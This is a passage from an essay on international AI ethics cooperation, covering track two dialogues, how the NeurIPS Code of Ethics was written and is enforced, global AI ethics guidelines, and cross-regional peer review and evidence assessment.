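The strongest claim that a dialogue changed practice concerns nuclear weapons. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had agreed that humans should control decisions to launch them, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The dialogue may have helped, especially on the Chinese side. But the United States had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022, and the participants have not published evidence of how their discussions reached either president.

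Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the IDAIS series, has said that many governments, including China's, used its statements in making policy, but he named no policy in the published remark. A safety test from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank, may show their influence. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the test originally listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", and a later version renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines". The new name resembles the language of the Beijing statement, but "red line" is a common phrase in Chinese politics, so this is weak evidence of influence. No leading developer appears to have announced that it spends a third of its research budget on safety.

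Much of the research on such meetings also comes from people close to them. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum. Fynn Heide, who now runs it, co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers. They know the subject well, but they have a professional interest in finding that meetings are worthwhile.

Organisers could provide better evidence without spending much. A workshop with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them at random, then check whether those who attended later cited or wrote with foreign colleagues more often than those who didn't. Groups that write joint documents could also publish the early drafts and comments, without names if necessary, so that readers could see who objected to what and whether anyone changed their mind.

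### The same few people

Critics object that the same people attend every meeting, and the published lists support this. Andrew Yao has taken part in all five IDAIS meetings. Six of the 14 members of Singapore's 2026 steering committee had signed the first IDAIS statement, based on the signatories named in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A seventh member, Meserole, came from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

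Repeated attendance has some advantages. Meserole said that relationships formed at dinners and in side conversations helped the dialogue survive when it moved online during the pandemic. Regular members can also bring in others. Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Tsinghua side, described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who meet among themselves, though not all attend every round.

Organisers can keep some of these advantages while inviting new people. Suppose ten American and ten Chinese researchers attend each of five meetings. If the same people come every time, 100 American–Chinese pairs get to know one another. If newcomers replace half of each side every time, each later meeting adds 75 new pairs (100 − 5 × 5), for a total of 400. Half the participants at each later meeting would still have met before. The new places would do the most good if they went to younger researchers, who have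 more years ahead to cite and work with the people they meet.

### Whether participants can speak freely

Participants may also be unable to say what they think, so organisers usually keep the discussion private and publish only what everyone accepts. One example is the eighth round of a track two dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025. The talks were off the record, but the organisers published the conclusions and the delegates' names, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

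Meeting in private protects participants from journalists more than from their own governments. Track two dialogues exist partly to inform officials, so participants have to assume that officials may hear what they said. Schneider's use of unnamed countries helps people discuss accidents, which both governments want to avoid. It would help less with domestic surveillance, because a scenario about police tracking a minority would hardly disguise which government the speaker was criticising. Agreement in such a meeting is therefore better evidence of what participants can safely endorse than of everything they believe.

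Confidentiality also makes these talks less useful to other researchers. If a participant points out a mistake in a paper, researchers who weren't there won't hear about it and may keep citing the paper. Ethicists who want to change their field's arguments would need to publish at least some of the exchange, perhaps as a pair of articles that both sides approve beforehand.

### Passing useful knowledge to a rival

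Some officials worry that a meeting could teach a rival how to build more powerful AI, or reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) argues that organisers can avoid both problems by choosing topics such as lessons from regulation, red lines, and ways to detect abnormal behaviour in AI systems. The paper does not consider espionage against attendees, which no choice of topic would prevent.

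One side may also hold talks to learn about the other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that it helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them. She was talking about official dialogue, but Chinese academics who hear such arguments have good reason to be guarded with American visitors.

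The risk is small for most topics in AI ethics, but not all. Explaining how to correct facial recognition's errors with minorities would make the software fairer, but it would also help police track them more accurately. Researchers who fear this could still discuss with foreign colleagues whether anyone should use the software, without discussing how to improve it.

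## Shared norms: who writes them and who accepts them

A conference can make a rule a condition of publication, so the people who write its rules also set standards for authors in other countries. The experts who signed statements in Venice and London had no such power. Usually, a committee drafts a conference rule, other researchers comment on it, the conference adopts it, and reviewers and chairs apply it to papers. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has been through all four steps.

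### How NeurIPS wrote its code

In 2021 the NeurIPS board asked the conference's general chair to form a committee on ethics guidelines. NeurIPS (2021) praised the committee's wide range of views and named three researchers in AI ethics, two legal scholars and two machine learning researchers. The members varied more by discipline than by country. Those seven and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato wrote the provisional code that NeurIPS released in 2022. Zhao and colleagues report that the eight worked for American universities, American multinationals and one Australian university, and that none was based in Asia.

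There was some consultation. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji et al., 2022) invited people to an open discussion at that year's conference, on 29 November, and gave an email address for questions. The conference was in New Orleans, and China still quarantined arriving travellers, so probably few researchers from Chinese universities attended the discussion.

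NeurIPS adopted the Code in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by the committee's chairs (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023), thanks 14 other contributors. The 17 people named are the eight people who wrote the draft and nine others, among them Alice Oh of KAIST, a university in South Korea. The complaint that nobody in Asia helped to write the Code is therefore true only of the draft. None of the 17 appears to have worked at a Chinese institution, despite China's large share of the conference's papers. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published the comments it received or a list of changes, so outsiders can't tell what difference the new contributors made.

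### What authors must do

The NeurIPS rule on consent covers any paper that creates a dataset from "real data of real people". According to the NeurIPS website, authors should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. A team that films a crowd without consent can therefore still publish if reviewers accept its reasons. Authors using an existing dataset should check with its creators that the data is still available, and should not use anything the creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise it. Since 2022 NeurIPS has also kept a list of withdrawn datasets that authors can check.

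These two rules don't cover the reuse of old footage that hasn't been withdrawn. The consent rule applies only to papers that create a dataset, and the other rule applies only once a dataset's makers withdraw it. Authors in every country therefore can't use Duke's videos, which Duke withdrew, but they can use Market-1501, the supermarket footage from Beijing, until its makers withdraw it. Under a third clause, every dataset should expose as little identifiable information as possible unless the people in it gave informed consent. A strict reviewer could use that clause against Market-1501, but a lenient one might not.

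Several other clauses refer authors to local rules. Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate where the work takes place, and follow their own institution's procedures for research on people, or an informal equivalent if it has none. In 2022, the ethics chairs chose not to require approval by an institutional review board because access to such boards varies greatly between countries.

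Deferring to local rules is more troubling for surveillance. Authors should consult local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, but the law may permit exactly what an ethicist would object to. Under the Code, though, nobody in any country should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics or endanger people's well-being.

### What happens to an author who breaks the Code

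Authors mostly encounter the Code through ethics review. When an ordinary reviewer flags a paper, ethics reviewers write additional reports and suggest changes, but the programme committee alone decides whether to accept it. NeurIPS (2026) described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive in its call for ethics reviewers. The committee rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds, doing so only for gross violations, and has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

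NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions in the Code's first year. Of these, 395 were in the main track, including 53 flagged for failing to comply with the Code. A flag means only that a reviewer suspects a problem; in the datasets track a year earlier, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers, and the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four.

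None of these counts is broken down by country. But Luccioni and colleagues mention that the ethics chairs searched the unflagged papers for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". Because so much of the work on tracking people comes from China, this search probably picked out papers by Chinese authors more often. It may still have been justified, since such research can do more harm than most.

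The written penalties are now harsher than what happens in practice. On its standing web page, NeurIPS reserves only the right to refuse to present a paper. In its 2026 handbook, it reprints the Code and adds that it may investigate a breach at any time, even after publication. It may then revoke the paper's publication, remove the author from reviewing, or inform other conferences and the author's employer.

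This addition may have begun as a copying error. In an earlier 2026 handbook, NeurIPS placed the same passage under the Code of Ethics, but the passage allowed it to investigate breaches of the Code of Conduct, which deals with matters like plagiarism and fraud. Under the passage, NeurIPS may even notify the employers of "colluding parties", a phrase from the rules against reviewers who secretly favour their friends. Even so, an author in Hangzhou could now lose a published paper under a clause that NeurIPS seems to have adopted without public consultation.

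Otherwise the Code has changed little. Bengio and colleagues called it an initial version and promised to update it with community feedback. The rules on consent and withdrawn datasets are identical on the standing page and in the 2026 handbook, and NeurIPS doesn't appear to have announced a general revision.

### One rule, two reasons

Authors can comply with a norm without agreeing with it. Countries would find it easier to agree if people didn't have to settle their moral theories first. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people support the same rule but justify it from different values. One example could be a rule close to the one at NeurIPS, requiring researchers who film identifiable people for a dataset to get their consent or publish the reason they couldn't.

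One ethicist may start from the principle that individuals are entitled to decide what others do with their image. On this view, a researcher must ask before filming people, because filming them without asking makes that decision for them.

Another argument may start from the duties of a role. Students and neighbours trust a professor not to exploit them. Secretly turning their daily lives into research material abuses that trust, so again the researcher must ask permission. This second argument has something in common with Confucian ethics, but an ethicist in Boston or Beijing could hold either one.

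Although both ethicists support the rule, they may apply it differently.

| Case | Argument from individual control | Argument from the duties of a role |
|---|---|---|
| Posters announce the filming and nobody objects | Not enough, because silence is not a decision | Perhaps enough, if people know and trust the researchers |
| A residents' committee agrees for everyone | Not enough | Perhaps enough, if the committee really speaks for them |
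| A foreign company reuses the footage | Needs consent that covers the new use | Unclear, because the company has no relationship with the people filmed |

Similarly, the NeurIPS ethics reviewers objected to the Duke videos mainly because the students had not consented, whereas Ge and colleagues gave the reason in their published paper as a "violation of data collection terms". Only the lack of consent also raises doubts about Market-1501. They do warn in the same paper, though, that tracking systems often rely on footage of people who never agreed to be filmed.

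The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms which everyone can accept for their own reasons may have little content. This is a fair criticism of a rule such as "respect privacy", but it is less convincing against the consent rule, which specifies what a researcher must do before switching on a camera. A rule with two independent justifications may also last longer, because it can survive if people abandon one. But the table suggests that drafters would have to agree on difficult cases as well as on the rule.

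Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Authors who follow the Code only because they need a NeurIPS paper are closer to parties to a truce. When CCF called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting to NeurIPS in 2026, it was asking for something that would also remove such authors' main reason to comply.

### The same words in many guidelines

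Comparisons of AI ethics guidelines find that they share many terms. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents and found transparency in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and privacy in 47, but no principle in all 84. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found fairness in all of them, privacy in 97% and transparency in 94%.

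Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in one set and 97% of those in the other. The second team chose well-known documents and counted a broad theme as present if a document mentioned any of several related ideas. These percentages depend heavily on such choices. The larger set was far from global, since the United States and Britain produced more than a third of it and no African or South American country had a document of its own. Jobin and her co-authors found that the documents disagreed about what the principles mean, why they matter and how to carry them out.

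Governments can accept the same principle and interpret it differently. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance (Digital Watch, *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*). China and Britain both voted for it (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*), yet China has social credit schemes and British police scan faces in crowds. Neither government had to settle the definitions before voting, so a Chinese official could reply that separate blacklists for fraud are not social scoring, and a British one that looking for wanted suspects is not mass surveillance.

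Even conferences in related fields differ on consent. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which covers papers on language processing, tells reviewers to check whether authors failed to obtain informed consent "where required". An author whose institution doesn't require consent may meet this guideline without obtaining it, but would have to explain the lack of consent to NeurIPS if the paper created a dataset of real people.

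### Codes with other authors

UNESCO tried to involve every region. In March 2020, its director-general appointed 24 independent experts, chosen for geographical balance, and they produced a first version in six weeks of work. They revised it after a consultation from June to August, and member states then had until the end of the year to comment, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The consultation included online surveys, regional meetings and a public deliberation organised from Montreal. CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* counts 611 participants in the deliberation, from more than 54 countries.

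UNESCO's wider drafting process may have affected the content. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has separate policy areas on culture and on international development, which the NeurIPS Code does not address. But UNESCO's mandate includes culture, so a narrower committee could have included these areas too.

Governments also had the final say, as the dispute over the term "harmony" showed. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the text, but the United States was not a member at the time. It left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The Recommendation is not binding even on the states that adopted it, and no conference rejects a paper for breaching it.

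The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 came from a much narrower group. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued them with Peking University, Tsinghua University, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an association of Chinese companies. One of the 15 principles calls for informed consent and for ways to withdraw data, so a Chinese supporter of consent rules can cite a domestic text. However, that principle concerns people affected by an AI system in use, and it is unclear whether it covers people filmed for a dataset. The drafters were at least as concentrated in one region as the NeurIPS drafters, though they too wrote about what AI should do for all humankind.

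Scholarly societies and conferences often adapt one another's codes. ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, drafted one in February 2026. Its *Ethics* (2026) says the ICLR code inspired the draft, and traces the ICLR code to European rules on research integrity and to a code from AAAI, an AI society, which adapted it from the ACM's. FAccT (2026) tells reviewers to judge ethical concerns by the ACM code itself. ICML, another large machine learning conference, adapts the research rules in its *Publication Ethics* from NeurIPS guidelines.

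Adapting an existing code saves work and helps authors who submit to several conferences. But it also lets a small committee influence many more authors than it consulted, including those who submit to conferences in other countries.

| Norm | Who wrote it | Who adopted it | Effect on an author's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | A committee, at first with nobody in Asia | One conference | Revision, or rarely rejection |
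| UNESCO Recommendation | Experts from every region, then governments | 193 states | None directly |
| Beijing AI Principles | Chinese research institutions and companies | The same institutions | None at international conferences |
| Codes derived from the ACM's | Societies and conference organisers | Conferences such as FAccT | Depends on the conference |

The norm that the widest group helped write has the least effect on individual papers. The norm that conference chairs can enforce came from a small committee. Conferences could broaden that committee without involving governments, for example by choosing drafters from every region that sends them many papers.

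### One code or a common core

A single code has practical advantages. Datasets and papers cross borders, so a rule against using withdrawn footage achieves little if researchers in other countries can still use it. A conference also needs to treat its authors alike. If it excused authors in one country from explaining why they lacked consent, the people in their footage would have less protection, and authors elsewhere would reasonably complain.

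Critics can object that a "shared" code is often just one region's rules. The history of the NeurIPS Code partly supports this, because eight people from a few countries drafted it and Chinese authors had to follow it to publish. A rule can also assume institutions that exist mainly in rich countries, as a requirement for review boards would have.

A rule's origin doesn't show whether it is right. Students in Hangzhou may object to secret filming as strongly as students in North Carolina, and the Beijing Principles also endorse consent. The universities, companies or officials who write regional codes may want to protect local practice. A code from Beijing might not cover police surveillance, for example, and American technology companies might prefer a weak rule on consent.

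A fairer test of whether a code exports one region's rules is whether people elsewhere could change it. Drafters could circulate the text in several languages, with difficult cases attached, and publish the objections along with their own replies. If researchers in India or Brazil argued against a clause and the drafters gave no good answer, the charge of exporting rules would be justified. Nobody outside the committee can apply this test to the NeurIPS Code, because the objections and replies are not public.

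The alternative is a short common core with regional rules for applying it. The core would cover what affects people or researchers in other regions, such as getting consent or publishing a reason for not getting it, and announcing dataset withdrawals and respecting them. Regional rules could specify which body approves a study, what notice people receive before filming, and how much participants are paid. The NeurIPS Code already partly works this way in its clauses on pay and institutional review.

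A shared core with local rules seems better than a fully uniform code, but only if the local rules can add to the core without cancelling it. Local law can decide how long footage is stored, but the core has to set the limit on tracking a minority through a city, and researchers from countries where such tracking happens need to help write that limit.

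## Cross-regional review of papers, research ethics and evidence

Conference reviewers apply the conference's rules and judge which papers are good enough. If most of them work in a few countries, authors from those countries may have an advantage, and the reviewers may miss a problem that would be obvious to someone elsewhere. One response is cross-regional review, in which organisers require reviewers from more than one region. Organisers can use it to review papers, the ethics of a study, or the evidence on a whole subject.

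### Reviewers from the author's own country

The best evidence that a reviewer's location matters comes from the physical sciences. Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy examined 204,718 submissions to 60 Institute of Physics Publishing journals from 2018 to 2022 in *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*. They published the full study in PNAS in 2025.

Acceptance rates alone could not have shown bias, because papers from some countries may be better on average. The researchers therefore compared reviewers of the same paper. If a Japanese physicist's paper goes to one reviewer in Japan and one in Italy, its quality can't explain why one of them likes it more. The reviewer in Japan might be generous to everyone, so the researchers also adjusted for how favourable each reviewer was on other papers.

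After both adjustments, reviewers from the corresponding author's country were 4.78 percentage points more likely to give a positive review (95% confidence interval 3.78 to 5.78). A positive review meant any recommendation other than rejection, including a request for revisions. Hindi (2025), in the University of Michigan news article *First Paper Friday*, slightly overstates the result by describing these reviewers as more likely to recommend acceptance.

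The comparison doesn't show why reviewers prefer papers from home. They may favour their compatriots, understand the work better or share the authors' view of which problems matter, and some may know the authors. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers. In *Ten simple rules for suggesting reviewers during a paper submission*, editors write that they are immediately suspicious if every suggested reviewer comes from one place. If authors in the IOP data suggested friendly colleagues nearby, that would account for part of the preference.

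### Whether hiding names helps

Journals could try to remove the preference by hiding authors' names, but Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy changed their conclusion about whether this works. In the first version of their study, *Lack of Peer Reviewer Diversity Advantages Authors from Wealthier Countries* (2024), they reported that anonymity reduced the preference to a level no longer statistically significant, and they called anonymity "an attractive tool". In a later version, *Lack of peer reviewer diversity advantages scientists from wealthier countries*, they described the analysis as exploratory and found no significant reduction. They kept that conclusion in the version published in PNAS.

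The set of submissions and the 4.78-point estimate stayed the same, so the change concerned only the test of anonymity. The reversal may be partly due to what the researchers compared. The first abstract compares the preference that remained among anonymous papers with zero, while the later ones report whether anonymity made the preference smaller. If the preference were 4.8 points for named papers and 4.1 for anonymous ones, but the second figure were uncertain by five points either way, it would not be significantly different from either zero or 4.8. The abstracts don't explain the reversal, and the researchers may also have changed the analysis.

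The test relied on a policy that IOP introduced at different journals at different times. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy explain in *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* that the publisher strongly encouraged authors to anonymise their papers but did not force them. Authors who agreed may have differed from those who refused, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the timing of the policy, which made some papers more likely to be anonymous for reasons unrelated to their authors. A poster about the study by Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy reports a resulting reduction of 0.67 points, with a P value of 0.07, which missed their significance threshold of 0.01. Anonymity may therefore have had a small effect, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

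Even when authors' names are hidden, reviewers can often guess where a paper comes from by its topic, data or references, or find a version with names online. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined ICLR, which reviews papers anonymously. Among papers with borderline scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than others with the same scores. Nearly all of this gap came from papers that were identifiable through a preprint. The study concerns prestige, not nationality, and better-known institutions may have produced papers with strengths that the scores missed. FAccT and CHI already review papers anonymously, so AI ethics venues have little to gain from adopting anonymity.

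### From a preference to an advantage

When reviewers favor authors from their own country and a few countries supply most of the reviewers, authors from those countries have an unfair advantage because they are more likely to get a reviewer from home. Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy call this representation bias. The preference would help all authors equally if they had the same chance of getting a reviewer from home.

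The advantage to authors from a large country is reviewers' preference for papers from their own country, multiplied by the difference in how often these authors and others get a home reviewer. Suppose reviewers are 5 percentage points more likely to favour a paper from their own country. If authors from a large country get a home reviewer 40% of the time and other authors 5% of the time, the average advantage is 5 × (0.40 − 0.05), or 1.75 percentage points per review.

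The same calculation with the IOP figures gives smaller advantages. The last row uses Hindi's summary of the published paper, in which authors from the best-represented countries were 8 to 9 times as likely to get a reviewer from their own country as authors from less-represented countries with similar incomes.

| Author's country | Chance that a reviewer is from the same country | Average gain per review |
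|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.3% | 1.4 points |
| China | 26.6% | 1.3 points |
| India | 13.7% | 0.7 points |
| A rich country with few reviewers | about 3.6% | 0.2 points |

At these journals, representation bias gives American authors only about a 0.2-point advantage over Chinese authors. Authors in smaller countries lose more, whether their countries are rich or poor. The calculation assumes that reviewers everywhere favor authors from their own country equally. The figures for AI conferences could be quite different. For instance, when Chinese researchers declined to review for NeurIPS in 2026, they reduced the chance that a Chinese author would get a reviewer from home.

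### Gaps that reviewer location can't explain

CHI, the human-computer interaction conference, has published acceptance figures by country. It accepted 1,705 of 6,730 submissions in 2026, or 25.3% (Mayer and Freeman, 2026, *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes*).

| | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers | Implied acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5% | 37.1% | 30% |
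| China | 15.7% | 12.5% | 20% |

Reviewer location alone is unlikely to produce a gap of about 10 points, although a small advantage in each review can add up when a paper has several reviewers. Suppose a paper needs three favourable reviews out of four, and each reviewer is favourable half the time. Its chance of acceptance is 31.3%. Adding the 1.75 points from the earlier example to each reviewer's chance raises this to 33.9%. Even if every reviewer came from the author's own country and favoured the paper by the full 5 points, the chance would be 39.1%, a gap of less than 8 points.

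Differences in subject could explain part of the gap. CHI sorts papers into 18 subcommittees, whose acceptance rates ranged from 15.8% for computational interaction to 33.6% for critical computing. If American authors had sent all their papers to the subcommittees with the highest rates, and those rates had stayed the same, about 30% would have been accepted, which is roughly their actual rate. Choice of subcommittee alone could therefore explain the American result only if American authors took nearly every place in the most favourable subcommittees. Narrower topics within a subcommittee could still matter, as could the quality of the work and the English.

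Mayer and Freeman warn that topic, submission volume and institutional support all influence these totals. The conference could narrow down the explanations by publishing acceptance rates by country within each subcommittee, along with reviewers' countries. Their companion article, *Insights Into Submitting Authors of the Papers Track*, already breaks down submissions by country and subcommittee, so the organisers have most of the data.

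A gap between countries can also open before any outside reviewer sees a paper. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 110,303 submissions to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. *Science* accepted 8.3% of papers from the United States and Canada but only 2.5% of those from China. Editors reject most submissions before outside review. After the researchers adjusted for topic, team size and the prestige of the institution, Chinese papers still did worse both at this stage and in the later decision.

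Authors with Chinese surnames also did worse than other authors at nearly every stage, even when both worked in the United States. In chemistry, by contrast, Qiu and colleagues found no citation discount for scientists with Chinese names outside China. But Zhang and colleagues could not measure the quality of papers independently, and they note that Chinese universities used to pay researchers for articles in famous journals. Those payments may have encouraged researchers to submit papers that had little chance of acceptance.

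FAccT, the main specialist conference in AI ethics, has not published comparable figures. Its report on the 2026 conference lists 985 submissions, 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, and sorts the 325 accepted papers into six subject areas, but it doesn't break down authors, reviewers or area chairs by country. We therefore can't calculate FAccT's acceptance gap or its authors' access to reviewers from their own country.

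### Differences between individual reviewers

Reviewers from the same country also disagree a great deal. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers on H1 Connect, a site where invited experts recommend published work. In their simplest model, differences in the experts' severity explained 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers explained 18%. In a fuller model, which also accounted for experts valuing different qualities in a paper, the experts explained 61% and the papers and journals together explained 7%. The countries of authors and experts explained less than 1%.

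Ward and colleagues conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias", but their result doesn't contradict IOP's. If half of all reviews are positive, a 4.78-point preference among the 15% of reviewers who share the author's country explains only about 0.1% of the variation in reviews. For an author submitting one paper, an unusually harsh reviewer is a much greater risk than a foreign one. Over thousands of papers, harsh and generous reviewers roughly cancel out, but the home preference still matters because it always pushes in the same direction.

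Experts on H1 Connect choose which papers to recommend, and the lowest rating is "Good", so the papers probably vary less in quality than conference submissions do. Still, conference organisers who can get one more review per paper might make decisions fairer by adding any competent reviewer, even one from a region already represented on the panel.

### Matching papers with reviewers from several regions

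AAAI, a large general AI conference, used regional matching in 2021. Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, who ran the system as organisers, describe it in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022). Software scored each pair of paper and reviewer from 0 to 1, based on the reviewer's expertise and stated interest, and then looked for the assignment with the highest total. The organisers divided the world into five regions and added a bonus of 0.1 for each region represented among a paper's reviewers. The software would therefore choose a reviewer from a new region with a score of 0.72 over one from an already represented region with 0.80, but would not do so if the first reviewer's score were 0.65.

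In a simulation using the conference's data, the bonus reduced the number of papers with reviewers from the same region by 24.1% and lowered the average match score by only 0.85%. Leyton-Brown and colleagues wanted to widen the range of views and make it harder for groups of researchers to arrange favourable reviews for one another. They did not report whether the bonus changed which papers the conference accepted.

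Newer software can do this for much larger conferences. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, tested a method on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers. The method took 18 minutes, while the AAAI method took almost five hours. A score for regional diversity rose from 0.62 to 0.90, which appears to mean that a paper's four reviewers came from about 3.6 different regions on average, up from 2.5. The quality of the matches fell by 2.6%, but that figure includes the effect of other rules, such as keeping co-authors off the same paper. On a smaller dataset, the regional bonus alone reduced match quality by 0.6%.

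The real loss could be larger because Cui and colleagues assigned reviewers to regions at random. In their data, a specialist in any subject was as likely to work in one region as another. In reality, few specialists in Brazilian data protection law work outside Latin America, so a conference that required reviewers from four regions for a paper on that subject might have to use some who know little about it.

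The usual rules also don't target representation bias. In 2021 AAAI tried to give each paper reviewers from different regions, regardless of the author's region. In 2022 it required at least one reviewer from outside the author's region, according to *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022). If a Kenyan author's reviewers work in California, Beijing and Munich, the panel already satisfies both rules, so neither helps the author get an African reviewer, while an American author can still have one American reviewer.

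Organisers could remove the advantage by barring all reviewers from the author's country, but they would lose the people most likely to know the local facts. Giving every author a reviewer from their own country would be equally fair, but many countries don't have enough reviewers. A reviewer quota for every paper would be even harder to meet. Mayer and Freeman's table of authors at CHI 2026 includes only about 94 from African institutions. If all of the roughly 6,700 submissions needed an African reviewer and the conference recruited from this group, each author would have to read more than 70 papers. FAccT reviewers read an average of 4.4 in 2026 and already found the workload heavy.

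A narrower rule would make better use of scarce reviewers. Authors could state which country their data or participants come from, and the organisers would look for one reviewer who knows that country. A paper on credit scoring in Kenya would get a Kenyan reviewer, while a proof about fairness measures could go to a reviewer from any country. The Kenyan reviewer wouldn't have to live in Kenya, although someone who left 20 years ago may know less about mobile lending there than a local graduate student.

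Organisers would also need to recruit beyond their usual contacts. FAccT approached previous reviewers, colleagues and people who had submitted papers, and still found fewer reviewers than it wanted. All three groups are likely to come mainly from countries already well represented at the conference, so these methods may miss other qualified people. *Ten simple rules for suggesting reviewers during a paper submission* cites a report that reviewers in developing regions contribute few reviews relative to the research published there.

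Conferences could test regional matching with little extra work. NeurIPS has assigned some reviewers partly at random to make cheating harder, so chance sometimes decides which of two equally suitable reviewers from different regions gets a paper. Organisers could compare the reviews in those cases to see whether reviewers from the authors' region raised different objections, asked for different literature, or were only more lenient.

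### Ethics review by more than one region

Ethics review needs far fewer people than ordinary peer review, because most papers don't raise a serious ethical problem. NeurIPS would have needed about 1,000 ethics reports in 2023 if two reviewers from different regions had assessed each flagged paper. Three ordinary reviews for every submission would have come to about 40,000.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language processing, spread the leadership of its ethics committee across regions, with Karën Fort in France, Min-Yen Kan in Singapore and Yulia Tsvetkov in the United States as its first co-chairs. Another early member, Luciana Benotti, worked in Argentina. The committee prepares guidance for the society's conferences, where ethics review of individual papers follows much the same steps as at NeurIPS. A committee like this needs little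 besides its members' time, but nobody seems to have studied whether its regional membership has changed any decision.

Such a committee also can't help with problems that nobody flags. Suppose a team collects voice recordings in a village with the permission of the local chief. A reviewer in Boston may see the word "consent" and move on, while a reviewer who knows the area may realise that villagers could not have refused. Unless one of the ordinary reviewers has that knowledge, the ethics committee will never see the paper. Organisers could catch some of these cases by sending a random sample of unflagged papers to ethics reviewers in the region where the data comes from.

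The recordings already exist by the time a conference reviews the paper. The TRUST code, which an EU-funded project published in 2018, applies earlier. It has 23 articles for research in poorer countries and is meant to stop "ethics dumping", in which researchers go abroad to do what their own institutions would not allow. The code requires approval from an ethics committee in the host country wherever one exists, even if a committee in the researchers' own country has already approved the study. The European Commission has adopted the code as a reference for research it funds.

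Under the rule, a researcher in Berlin who wants to interview content moderators in Nairobi has to apply to ethics committees in both countries. The Kenyan committee may know which questions could get a moderator fired, and the German one can check that the team isn't avoiding stricter rules at home. The second application takes time and sometimes requires a fee, and some local committees have little experience with AI. But the team may learn about a mistake before it collects data. The effect on the quality of AI research is unknown, since no one seems to have compared projects with one approval to projects with two.

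The rule fits interviews better than datasets. If a team in London downloads public videos showing people in 50 countries, it hasn't clearly done research in any of them, and it could hardly apply to 50 committees. Even with only ten committees, if each approves 95% of sound projects and decides independently, only about 60% of sound projects would pass all ten. A workable version would require local approval when researchers recruit people in a country or deliberately collect data about its residents. For a worldwide dataset, one panel with members from several regions would be more practical.

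The TRUST code also assumes that richer researchers study people in poorer places, which doesn't fit the Duke videos of American students. A rule that protects people wherever they live would have let Duke's review board object to later uses of the videos in Hangzhou or London, just as a Chinese board could object to American uses of the Beijing supermarket footage.

### Assessing the evidence together

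Researchers from different regions can also work together to review the evidence on a whole subject and report what it shows. Two international bodies do this for AI, though both cover much more than ethics.

The International AI Safety Report began with a decision at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. China's nominee was Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. A team of writers prepared the text and kept control of its content, while panel members and outside reviewers commented. The British government supplied the secretariat. A second edition followed in February 2026 without the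 backing of the United States.

The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel must produce a yearly summary of the evidence without recommending particular policies. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

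The nationality limit makes the UN panel very different from a conference's pool of reviewers. China and the United States can each have at most 5% of the seats, although about three quarters of NeurIPS authors in 2025 worked in one of the two. The limit gives researchers from smaller countries a voice they would not get from a pool based on publications. It may also leave out some leading specialists on a technical question, though the panel could still consult them.

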